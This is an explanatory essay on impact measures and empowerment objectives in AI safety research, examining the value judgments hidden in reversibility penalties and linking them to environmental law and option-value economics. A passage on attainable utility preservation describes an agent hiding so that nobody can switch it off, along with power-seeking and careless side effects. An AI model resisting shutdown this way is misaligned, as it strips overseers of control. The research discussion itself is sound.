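# Value judgments in objectives that preserve reversibility, options and empowerment

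## What objectives that keep options open are, and why they seem neutral

An option-preserving objective rewards an artificial agent for keeping states of the world or goals attainable, or penalises it for making them unattainable. Most objectives in AI specify an outcome, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel, whereas an option-preserving objective scores the agent on how much remains possible, either for the agent itself or for the people it works among. Some researchers subtract a penalty for lost options from an ordinary task reward, so that a robot does its job without damaging the room. Others make increasing options the whole objective, most recently in proposals for AI systems that would expand what people can do without finding out what they want.

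Either way, the designer seems to avoid specifying what is good, which is much of the appeal. Whether the designer really avoids it depends on the formulas, which contain more choices than they appear to.

### The vase nobody listed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only the box. Omitting the vase from the reward function gives it a value of zero, so the robot will break it for even the smallest gain in speed. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets, the walls and anything else in the room. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalize every possible disruption.

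A side effect, such as a broken vase, is a change an agent causes that its task did not require. An impact measure is a number for how much an agent has changed the world, and designers usually subtract it from the task reward. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) connect the difficulty of avoiding side effects with the frame problem, which AI researchers have known since the 1960s. The problem is that a description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes. For a robot in an office, far more things should stay the same than should change. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents, therefore called for a general heuristic against side effects instead of explicit lists.

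*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two small examples to show that an obvious heuristic, banning irreversible change, is too blunt. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly and a vase stands in the way. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. By default, both agents will break something that can't be mended, but only the second needs to, because the first can go around the vase and lose a little time. A rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would save the vase but also forbid omelettes, however large the reward for making one. The paper therefore penalizes irreversible damage instead of banning it, so that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

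### A price on lost options

Explaining objectives that keep options open requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical reward. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including details such as where a robot stands and whether a vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads, perhaps with some randomness, to the next state. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

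Krakovna and colleagues replace the task reward r with

r − β · d

where d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline, meaning the state or course of events with which one compares the result of an action, and β sets how much a unit of deviation costs. They then give a general form for d:

d = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current) )

Here x ranges over a set of things that might matter, such as states to reach or goals to pursue. Vₓ(baseline) is how well someone could attain x from the baseline state, and Vₓ(current) is how well they could attain it from the state the agent has produced. The function f turns the difference into a penalty, and the weight wₓ sets how much x contributes to the sum.

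In relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, the things x are all the states of the environment. Vₓ is the reachability of state x, which is how surely and how soon the agent could bring x about if it tried its best. It is 1 if the agent is already in x, 0 if the agent can never get there, and, with a discount factor of 0.99, about 0.90 if x is ten certain steps away. The function f keeps losses and sets gains to zero. Every state has the same weight, one divided by the number of states, so the result is the average loss of reachability over all states.

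Suppose a room has two spots, A and B, and a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes four states. An agent that stays at A can still reach all four. An agent that breaks the vase on its way to B can reach only the two states in which the vase is broken. Ignoring discounting, its average loss of reachability, d, is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. If it walks around the vase instead, d is 0. If β is 1, the penalty is counted once, and the shortcut saves time worth 0.1, the agent goes around. If the vase is replaced with eggs, breaking them carries the same 0.5 penalty, but the agent breaks them if the omelette is worth 10.

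The agent spares the vase but breaks the eggs because a detour exists only around the vase, and because β happens to be the right size relative to the task reward. Nothing in the penalty makes eggs count for less than vases. If the owner is in a hurry and raises the value of the saved time from 0.1 to 1, the agent breaks the vase.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, uses the same formula with different terms. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) start from the observation that the ability to achieve one goal is linked to the ability to achieve others that seem unrelated. For example, someone who goes hiking cannot get to the airport as quickly. In AUP, each x is an auxiliary goal, a reward function that the agent is not supposed to pursue but whose attainability the penalty tracks. Vₓ is the most reward the agent could collect if it pursued x from now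 on. The baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing at this step. The function f is the absolute value, so the agent is penalized for becoming better at an auxiliary goal as well as for becoming worse.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses because they are concerned about agents that avoid shutdown. The penalty can look odd, since nobody minds a robot becoming more able to do the right thing. But an agent that hides in the factory so that nobody can switch it off keeps its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, and that ability is far greater than if it were off. A penalty on losses alone would miss this. If there is one auxiliary goal per state, each rewarding the agent for reaching that state, and f counts only losses, AUP reduces to relative reachability (given a technical condition about not revisiting states). *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial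 Intelligence* (2022) therefore treats relative reachability as a special case.

### Empowerment and human power

Empowerment comes from a different line of work, on how organisms and robots might choose what to do when they have no particular task. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and would rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues explain these preferences by preparedness, the idea that it is better, other things equal, to keep one's options open. Klyubin and colleagues originally described empowerment in 2005 as "how much control or influence" an agent has, as quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025).

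Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. In engineering terms, it is the capacity of the channel from those actions to those states.

Suppose an agent has four actions, each of which leads with certainty to a different state. The information an action carries about the next state is the uncertainty about that state before the action is known, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the agent chooses among the four with equal probability, the uncertainty is 2 bits (log₂ 4) beforehand and zero afterwards, so the action carries 2 bits. Unequal probabilities give less. For example, an agent that takes one action half the time and divides the other half evenly among the remaining three gets about 1.79 bits. Empowerment is the maximum over all possible choices of these probabilities, so here it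 is 2 bits. If two of the actions led to the same state, the agent could reach only three different states, and its empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If all four actions led to the same probability distribution over states, its empowerment would be 0.

In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) also note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. It doesn't depend on what those states are. Amodei and colleagues give the standard illustration, a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. An agent that can press the button or leave it alone gets at most one bit of empowerment from it, half as much as an agent that can step onto any of four squares.

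Designers have used empowerment in opposite ways. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an AI system's own empowerment, to keep it out of positions from which it could do great damage, but noted that such an agent might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. Other researchers want an AI system to maximise the empowerment of the person it serves.

The most developed recent descendant of that proposal is the human power metric of Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. An early version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a learning experiment in a small gridworld, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives a fuller account of the theory. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear connection to whether anyone attains a goal. For each goal a person might have, they therefore take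 the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. They raise each number to an exponent ζ greater than 1, add the results and take the base-2 logarithm. A person who can surely attain any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, the same as in the example above. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, a person with even odds on each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as someone who can surely attain only one goal. Further formulas combine power across people and over time, with extra protection for those who have least. The AI system is then more likely to choose actions that raise the total.

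### The choices inside the formula

Anyone who builds an objective of this family must choose the baseline, the set of things x, the discount factor, the weights w, the function f, and whose abilities V measures. The human power metric requires nearly all of the same choices, although it fits the form only loosely because it is not a penalty for deviation.

| Choice | Relative reachability | AUP | Human power metric |
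|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What would have happened had the agent done nothing, in the preferred version since its last action | What would happen if the agent did nothing at this step | None in the main version; the system compares its possible actions with one another |
| Set of x | Every state of the environment | Auxiliary reward functions that the designer supplies | Possible human goals, which together must cover every state |
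| Whose abilities | The agent's | The agent's | Each person's, according to a model of how people behave |
| Discount factor | One for reachability, which may be 1 | One for future reward | One for people's goals, another for the system's own planning |
| Weights w | Equal for all states | Equal for all auxiliary goals | Equal for all goals |
| Function f | Counts losses only | Counts losses and gains alike | Rewards reliable attainment over uncertain attainment |

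Some of the entries are so customary that they hardly look like decisions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that doing nothing is a common baseline in this literature. V usually consists of the agent's own abilities, even though the aim is to protect other people. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), the futures that AUP protects are the agent's own options. Heitzig and Potham make the same criticism of both AUP and relative reachability.

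The scale β is not part of d, but someone has to set it too. Turner and colleagues write it as λ and apply it after dividing the penalty by a normalising term. They suggest reading it loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward may be misspecified. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an extension of AUP, replaces the fixed number with one that the system calibrates as it runs.

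The sections that follow take these choices in turn, along with what it means for a change to be reversible at all.

### Goal-agnostic and value-agnostic

These objectives seem neutral because none of their formulas requires the designer to specify what people want. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that preserves its options for arbitrary objectives will often preserve them for the correct one, "even without knowing anything about it", and in their gridworlds randomly generated auxiliary goals achieved much of this effect. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as local, universal and task-independent. They repeat examples from the 2005 work in which one formalism covers money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. Heitzig and Potham explore whether a "completely goal-agnostic approach" is enough to make an AI system both safe and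 useful. Their system forms no beliefs about anyone's current goals, partly because they doubt that a machine could identify those goals.

An objective is goal-agnostic, in Heitzig and Potham's sense, if it can be used without knowing which goals people have. It does not follow that the objective is value-agnostic, or free of any judgment about what is good or important, which is a much stronger claim. For example, a librarian who knows nothing about her future readers can still stock the shelves, but she has to decide how much space to give law and how much to give chess.

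In 2018 Alexander Turner, the first author of the AUP paper, listed value-agnosticism among the properties an impact measure should have. He also listed goal-agnosticism, meaning that the measure should work alongside any task. A value-agnostic measure would be objective, in that an agent could compute it without a lot of complicated information about human goals. His example was the share of initially accessible states that are still accessible, which he contrasted with a neural network that outputs how much "bad change" has occurred.

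He had a strategic reason. Designers want an impact measure as insurance in case their attempt to teach an AI system human values fails. If the measure itself depends on learned values, it fails when that attempt fails. And if designers had a measure that reliably tracked human values, they could solve the original problem by telling the agent to minimise it.

A critic asked Turner to suppose that people had cared so much about human supremacy at board games that the victories of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, were a catastrophe. How could a measure built without any knowledge of values allow AlphaGo? Turner replied that people can still beat the program, for instance by switching it off, and that human goals are not of the form "never lose even once". He is probably right about human goals, but his reply is a claim about what people value, and without it there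 would be no reason to say that the measure gave the right answer. In July 2020 Turner added a note saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. He withdrew the whole checklist and gave no separate argument against value-agnosticism.

Turner's 2018 criterion covers what an agent must know to compute a number, but not the designer's decision about which number to compute. A more useful test for the designer's decisions is whether people with different moral views would have reason to choose differently. If they would, the choice is a value judgment, even if the designer made it for convenience without thinking about ethics.

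Some choices in these objectives are morally neutral. Heitzig and Potham express power in bits, for example, and no moral view gives anyone a reason to prefer another unit. Giving all states equal weight does involve a value judgment, even though a machine can count states without any ethics and the count therefore satisfies the 2018 criterion. One state may differ from another because a forest is gone, while a third differs only because a pebble lies a metre to the left. A conservationist has reason to weight these states unequally, and differently from a property developer. Leaving w at its default settles that disagreement by counting the moved pebble as much as the lost forest. The baseline raises a similar issue. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the status quo may already reflect human preferences, but a person whom the status quo serves badly can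 reasonably object. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge such judgments by calling six of their parameters normative, including both discount factors and the parameter that governs aversion to inequality.

Choosing the scale β is partly a factual question and partly a value judgment. It depends on how likely the task reward is to be faulty, which is a factual question, and to that extent Turner and colleagues' reading keeps morals out of the choice. But two designers who agree on that likelihood can still want different values of β if they disagree about how much worse a drained wetland is than a late delivery.

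Lindner and colleagues show what goes wrong when a designer tries to avoid value judgments. They describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for its production rate, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Of the several reactions that make the product, one releases a little waste, most of it toxic, and another releases more waste, all of it harmless, such as oxygen. The penalty steers the system to the toxic reaction. Changing the penalty's weight, β, doesn't fix this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of poison. The same penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so had no downside, because that too deviates from the baseline.

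The natural fix is to weight the waste by how harmful it is. Krakovna and colleagues suggest similar weights for relative reachability, since people "value the reachability of some states much more than others", and they propose learning the weights from human feedback. The measure would then depend on the learned human values that Turner, in 2018, had wanted to keep out of it. Lindner and colleagues say it is still an open question how to specify the value of a side effect.

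## When a change counts as reversible

In the strict sense, a change is reversible if the exact earlier state can return. In the practical sense, it is reversible if someone can restore a state that resembles the earlier one in the respects that matter, with acceptable effort and expense. A designer who wants an AI system to avoid irreversible changes has to choose between these senses. Every act is irreversible in the strict sense, and the practical sense requires someone to decide which respects matter and how much effort and expense is acceptable.

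In the strict sense, any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough, because time runs one way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of Jones, who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and can't get the afternoon back. Similarly, a couple who divorce will still have been married. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in thermodynamics, irreversibility is normal at ordinary scales and complete reversibility is unattainable in the real world. The strict sense is neutral because it doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it is useless to a robot because it counts both smashing a vase and walking across a room as irreversible.

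### The unreachability penalty

The simplest penalty for irreversible change applies the strict sense to a formal model of the world. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[ γᴺ ]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y when it follows π. E is the average over random outcomes, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over all policies. When γ is 1, delay doesn't lower R, so R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y under the best policy.

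The unreachability penalty is then

d = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

With γ at 1, the agent is penalized only for changes it might fail to undo. With γ at 0.99, a change that takes ten steps to undo carries a penalty of about 0.10. The agent has to restore the baseline state exactly, which causes problems when anything else in the world changes. In one of the test worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The starting state is lost whatever the agent does, so the penalty measured against it stays at its maximum of 1 throughout and has no influence on what the agent chooses.

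The penalty also doesn't reflect how much damage an action does. Breaking one vase makes the baseline unreachable, so R falls to 0 and d rises to 1. Bringing down a shelf of a hundred vases also gives 1, because that is the maximum value of d. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent that has already broken one vase can smash the other ninety-nine without increasing the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018–19 on the Box environment, a gridworld in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for each move, so it had a small incentive to take the short path. The researchers trained a simple learning agent with each penalty,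 trying eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that worked best. They scored the safe path as 1 and the corner as 0. The agent scored 0 with no penalty and also with the unreachability penalty, whichever of three baselines they used. It scored close to 1 with both relative reachability and AUP.

The unreachability penalty failed because pushing the box to the right is also irreversible in the strict sense. The agent can push the box back, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so the exact starting state never returns. Most people would say that the agent's position doesn't matter once the box is back in place. Krakovna and colleagues built that judgment into their scoring, which represents what the designer wants and is hidden from the agent. They needed a practical sense of reversibility to say which behaviour was right, even in a world of a few squares.

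Relative reachability does better because it counts how many states an action puts out of reach, but it weights the losses oddly. In a room where all that matters is a hundred vases, each either whole or broken, breaking one vase puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, for an average loss of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the loss to 0.75, and breaking all hundred raises it to just under 1. The first vase therefore adds slightly more to the loss than the other ninety-nine put together, and few owners would agree with that weighting.

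### A bucket of water

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives the standard example of how much the practical sense of reversibility depends on what people care about. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through, knocking the bucket into the pool on the way.

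How easily the robot can reverse the kick depends on what people care about. Armstrong imagines three owners. The first has an ordinary bucket of water and cares only about roughly how much it holds, so the robot can reverse the kick by dipping the bucket back into the pool. The second has balanced the salts for an industrial process, and restoring that balance takes a lot of difficult work. The third is a widow who has kept the water from her husband's last bath. She cares about the particular molecules, so nobody can restore the water.

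Armstrong argues that any measure of irreversibility must include some part of human preferences. A robot cannot follow a general policy of caution, such as walking around every bucket, because almost any action does large and irreparable harm according to some conceivable goal, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. It has to be able to kick a bucket when nobody cares about the contents and kicking is worthwhile, and both of those conditions are human value judgments.

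Replying under the post, Alexander Turner objected that AUP "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". He thought the purpose of an impact measure is to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want from the agent, and that molecules are irrelevant. That may be the right purpose, but it doesn't help a robot decide which bucket to spare. Victoria Krakovna, also replying, thought Turner's point about molecules missed Armstrong's objection. She restated the objection more generally, saying that a value-agnostic measure cannot capture whether the water is valuable to someone.

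Michael Cohen made the best attempt at an answer without human preferences. Suppose AUP monitors many possible goals. Hardly any of them depend on particular molecules, but some depend on the salts, and an agent pursuing one of those would have to recreate the mixture. The penalty would then be higher for a mixture that is hard to recreate than for one that is easy, even though nobody had told the robot about salts. Cohen was unsure whether AUP behaves this way. If it does, it would protect the industrial bucket but not the widow's. Goals that involve her husband's bathwater are so rare among all possible goals that they would barely affect the average, however much the water means to her.

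Donald Hobson proposed a more physical test, in which the robot would track the features of the world that best predict later events and count an action as reversible if it could restore those features. A bucket of water would count as important if it was headed for a nuclear reactor that explodes when the salts are wrong, but not if it was headed for a swimming pool. Armstrong replied that what people count as the same doesn't follow physical standards. Someone who just needs a liquid would accept tinted alcohol in place of the water, while the widow would accept no substitute.

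A designer might instead describe the world to the system in coarse terms that leave out molecules. Lindner and colleagues discuss this remedy and note that a more advanced system may benefit from changing its description to predict better, and the designer would then no longer control how detailed that description is. Another problem is that by choosing a coarse description, the designer has already decided which changes count. If the system's model records only the volume of water, it can't represent the widow's loss.

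### A file, a forest, a ring and a promise

The same question arises in cases less contrived than the bucket. Among these, deleting a file that has a backup comes closest to strict reversibility, because the restored file matches the old one bit for bit, and for nearly every purpose only the bits matter. Almost nobody would object to a system that treated this deletion as reversible, provided that the backup works and is recent. A backup from last night would be missing this morning's work. And an owner who deleted the file to get rid of its contents would prefer the deletion to be irreversible.

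Whether felling a forest is reversible depends partly on what people value in it. Sunstein notes that people can restore even lost forests, at considerable expense, and suggests that reversibility may be a continuum and that the useful question is what reversal would cost. Asking about cost works if everyone agrees on what counts as restoring the forest. A timber company that replants will have its timber again, but a conservationist may value the old forest for having grown there by itself, and planting can't supply that. Sunstein says some environmental philosophers value a wild river in the same way, for its origins and history, so they would not accept an artificial watercourse along the old bed as a substitute.

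Definitions also differ on how long recovery may take. Buhr and colleagues quote two from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The glossary of its fifth assessment report defined a change as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. The sixth report instead compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest". Suppose loggers clear a forest in a month and it grows back by itself in two hundred years. The clearing is irreversible under the older definition, but under the newer one it depends on the timescale chosen, since two centuries is a short time to a geologist and longer than a human lifetime. Buhr and colleagues therefore ask whose interest fixes the timescale.

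Replacing a lost heirloom with a perfect copy may not reverse the loss. If a jeweller replaces a lost wedding ring with an indistinguishable one, someone who wears rings as decoration is missing nothing, but for the family of the woman who wore the original, the replacement lacks the history that was the only reason the ring mattered. A system that judged states by its camera images would classify the loss as fully reversed.

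A broken promise leaves no object to restore. Someone who promised to drive a friend to hospital and didn't turn up can apologise, drive her to the next appointment and win her forgiveness, but the promise remains broken. Whether this puts things right is largely up to the friend. An observer who recorded only the positions of people and cars would not know there was anything to undo.

People with very different moral views would agree on whether deleting the file is reversible, so a designer who treats it as reversible is hardly taking a side. They would disagree about the forest and the ring, so a designer who settles those cases makes a moral choice, whether by writing it down or by leaving a feature out of the model.

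### Who pays for putting things back

The reachability formula measures how hard a change is to undo by counting the agent's own steps. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this treats a state as close if the agent could get there in one step, even if that step would be ruinously expensive. Another gap is that R measures what the agent could do if it tried its best, but nothing in the penalty makes it try. Suppose a robot spills a bucket in a workshop and could refill it in ten steps. If the baseline is the state in which it had done nothing, the robot is penalized about 0.10 for each step it leaves the bucket empty. If β is low or the next job is urgent, it moves on and leaves the spill for whoever works there to clean up. Likewise, an AI agent that deletes a database with a good backup has done something reversible by this measure, though an administrator may have to spend her weekend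 restoring it.

In the practical sense, whether a change is reversible depends on what cost somebody finds acceptable, and people differ in what they can afford. Buhr and colleagues observe that in ecology "irreversible" can mean that the parties involved have decided a change is too costly to reverse, and that reversibility often depends on money and public support. The same flood damage can therefore be reversible in a rich town and irreversible in a poor one. What the system is cautious about will depend on whether its designer measures the cost in money or as a share of what the victim has, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about which measure to use.

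Paying someone for a loss might also count as undoing it. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) separates the thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each one only describes or also evaluates. Sunstein explains that in the economic sense, an investment is irreversible if its cost can't be recovered. Opening a bank account is reversible, while buying office equipment is only partly so, because the equipment resells for less than it cost. In this sense, full compensation comes close to full reversal, since only money is at issue.

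Money plainly doesn't make up for some losses. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they mean that the species was unique and that they don't value it on the same scale as money. He adds that this doesn't make the species infinitely valuable, since people will give up only a limited amount to protect one. The United States Supreme Court wrote in 1987, without explaining why, that money damages can seldom make up for an environmental injury. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation or if the available remedy is not enough. He allows that outsiders may never know whether the remedy is enough.

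Someone who thinks that only people's welfare matters has reason to count damage as undone when compensation leaves the victim as well off as before, but someone who thinks that a place or a species matters in itself does not. An AI system that treats damage as reversible because its owner's insurance will pay relies on the view that only welfare matters.

### Irreversibility as a warning sign

All this could suggest that designers should drop the word "reversible", and so could its use in science. Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 articles on human-caused environmental change that relied on the idea of irreversibility or reversibility, and 74.7 per cent gave no definition. Of another 319 articles that used the words only in passing, 38.1 per cent included a warning. They conclude that irreversibility has become what philosophers call a thick concept in this field, one that both describes and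 evaluates, as "cruel" does.

But thick concepts can be useful, and there is a good case for keeping this one as a warning sign. *Irreversible Loss (2022)*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics*, gives three reasons to avoid some irreversible losses: avoiding them keeps options open under uncertainty, people care about some goods lasting beyond their own lives, and people may have duties to later generations. People who agree on little else can accept the first reason, since anyone may be wrong about what they will want. A warning also requires much less agreement than a measure. In the exchange about the bucket, Krakovna said that impact measures can depend on values as long as they require less information about human preferences than learning those preferences in full. Armstrong agreed, adding that people with very different values can agree on what counts as low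 impact.

A warning that a change is irreversible should not settle the decision. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but that nobody needs a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. To warrant special caution, the change must also be for the worse and large enough to matter. Often each option involves irreversible losses. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions avoids lasting changes to the climate, but the money spent on equipment to do it can't be recovered. In American environmental cases, some courts presumed that environmental harm was irreparable and stopped projects on that ground, but made an exception where stopping would itself do irreparable harm. For example, an order to close a logging road could keep crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the forest. A system that refused all irreversible actions could not choose in such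 a case.

American law also uses the idea more gently in the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed action but doesn't forbid them. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that the Act is meant to prevent the harm of deciding without this information, because officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just begun. Irreversibility here triggers a closer look, so a false alarm causes only some delay and paperwork. If an agent's designer uses irreversibility the same way, a vague definition does far less damage than it would in a penalty.

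AI companies have given their models similar guidance. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic lists how reversible a harm would be among the things a model should weigh. It also asks for special caution before destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before them. In the late-2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse and to tell users about side effects that are hard to undo. Neither company gives a formula for reversibility, so the model makes the first judgment and a person may make the second. This works well for deleted databases, which any competent model should recognise as worth a question, but less well for the widow's bucket, because a model that sees only water has no reason to ask.

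## What an unused option is worth

Even if everyone agrees that a change is irreversible, a designer who wants to penalize an AI system for making it has to decide how much the lost options were worth. Environmental economists met this problem in the 1970s, when they advised governments on whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced what economists call quasi-option value, which is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice because one may learn something before making it. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

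### Whether to develop a valley

Suppose a government can develop an untouched valley now, develop it later or leave it alone. Development can't be undone. Developing now brings in 3 immediately. In the later period, a developed valley is equally likely to bring a gain of 8 or a loss of 12, depending on whether its plants have a medical use, which nobody yet knows. An untouched valley is worth 0.

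Developing now is worth 3 + ½ × 8 − ½ × 12 = 1 on average. If the government waits but learns nothing, it faces the same gamble later without the initial 3. That gamble is worth −2, so the government leaves the valley alone and gets 0. The government should therefore develop now if it won't learn anything by waiting.

But suppose botanists settle the question by the later period. The government can then develop the valley if the plants are useless and leave it alone if they are valuable. Waiting is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4, which is more than developing now is worth.

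The quasi-option value is the worth of waiting with learning minus the worth of waiting without it, so here it is 4 − 0 = 4. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive it from a general two-period model. It is never negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the government in this example cares only about averages.

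The answer changes with the numbers:

| Chance of the good outcome | Loss in the bad outcome | Develop now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Best choice if someone will learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Wait |
| 80% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 2.4 | Develop |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Develop |

With an 80 per cent chance of the good outcome, waiting still has a quasi-option value of 2.4, but the government gives up more than that by delaying. The break-even chance is 75 per cent. The last row has the same chances as the first, but the person who supplied the figures cares less about the plants and puts the loss at 4 instead of 12, which alone reverses the decision.

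In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. In the first row, a planner who ignores the chance of learning would compare 1 with 0 and develop. If she subtracts the quasi-option value of 4 from the value of developing, she compares −3 with 0 and waits. In the second row, she compares 7 − 2.4 = 4.6 with 4 and develops. Fisher and Hanemann were responding to an economist who had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. They argued that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative.

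Like the penalty β · d in an impact measure, the tax discourages actions that remove options, but their sizes are set differently. Relative reachability would give the same d in all three rows, since development puts the same states out of reach each time. It would give the same d even if nobody was ever going to study the plants, which would make the quasi-option value zero. A designer could adjust β to match the tax, but she would need to know the probabilities, the prospects for learning and how bad the loss would be. The last of these is a value judgment whenever people disagree about what the plants are worth.

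Quasi-option value also differs from the value of information, which is what the government gains from learning if it makes the best decision both with and without the information. In the first row, learning raises the best available result from 1 to 4, so the information is worth 3. In the second, the government develops now whether or not the botanists will report, so the information is worth nothing. The quasi-option value is still 2.4 because it measures what the government would gain from learning if it waited. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some results of this kind need changing when a government can develop part of an area rather than only all or none of it.

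Fisher and Hanemann tried the method on a partly hypothetical case in 1989. Searchers had found a wild perennial relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to grow corn more cheaply. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit. Although the average future benefits were much higher for development ($3.111 billion) than for preservation ($0.763 billion), the option was worth $0.328 billion. Immediate development made sense only if its current benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

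Environmental economics has an older idea with the confusingly similar name of option value. In 1964, Burton Weisbrod wrote about people who might want to use something later, such as a park, and would pay now to keep it available. Economists came to define option value as the most a person would pay in advance for guaranteed access, minus the average benefit she expects from it. The difference comes from her attitude to risk and doesn't depend on her learning anything. According to the summary of Bishop (1982) in *Option value*, the difference can be positive, negative or zero for someone who dislikes risk. For example, a woman who visits the park only in years when she has money to spare may offer less than her expected benefit, because a fixed fee would hurt most in the years when she is short of money and stays at home.

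Investment theorists use "option value" in yet another sense, to mean the net value of preservation when learning is possible (Traeger 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). In the first row of the valley example, this is 4 − 1 = 3.

### Not knowing what one will want

In the valley, the government is unsure about a fact, but people also keep options open because they are unsure what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who first chooses an opportunity set, a set of alternatives from which she will later choose one. For example, people choose a restaurant for its menu and order later.

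Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one contained in it. He also assumed that if some extra dishes add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. For example, if a half portion of fish is no use to someone who can order a full portion, it is still no use once the restaurant adds soup. Kreps proved that anyone who ranks all menus consistently and meets these conditions behaves as though she had a list of possible future tastes and scored each menu A by

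V(A) = Σₛ max uₛ(x), with the maximum over the dishes x in A

Here s ranges over the possible tastes, and uₛ(x) is the value of dish x under taste s, with the weight of that taste already included.

Suppose a diner may be in one of two moods. In the first, fish is worth 3 and steak 1, and in the second, fish is worth 1 and steak 2. A menu's score is the sum of the values of her best available dish in each mood, so a fish-only menu scores 3 + 1 = 4, a steak-only menu scores 1 + 2 = 3, and a menu with both scores 3 + 2 = 5. She prefers having both, though she will eat only one. If the restaurant adds a cake worth 1 in either mood, the score stays at 5 because she would never order it. In this account, an option is worth something only if she would choose it in at least one of the listed moods.

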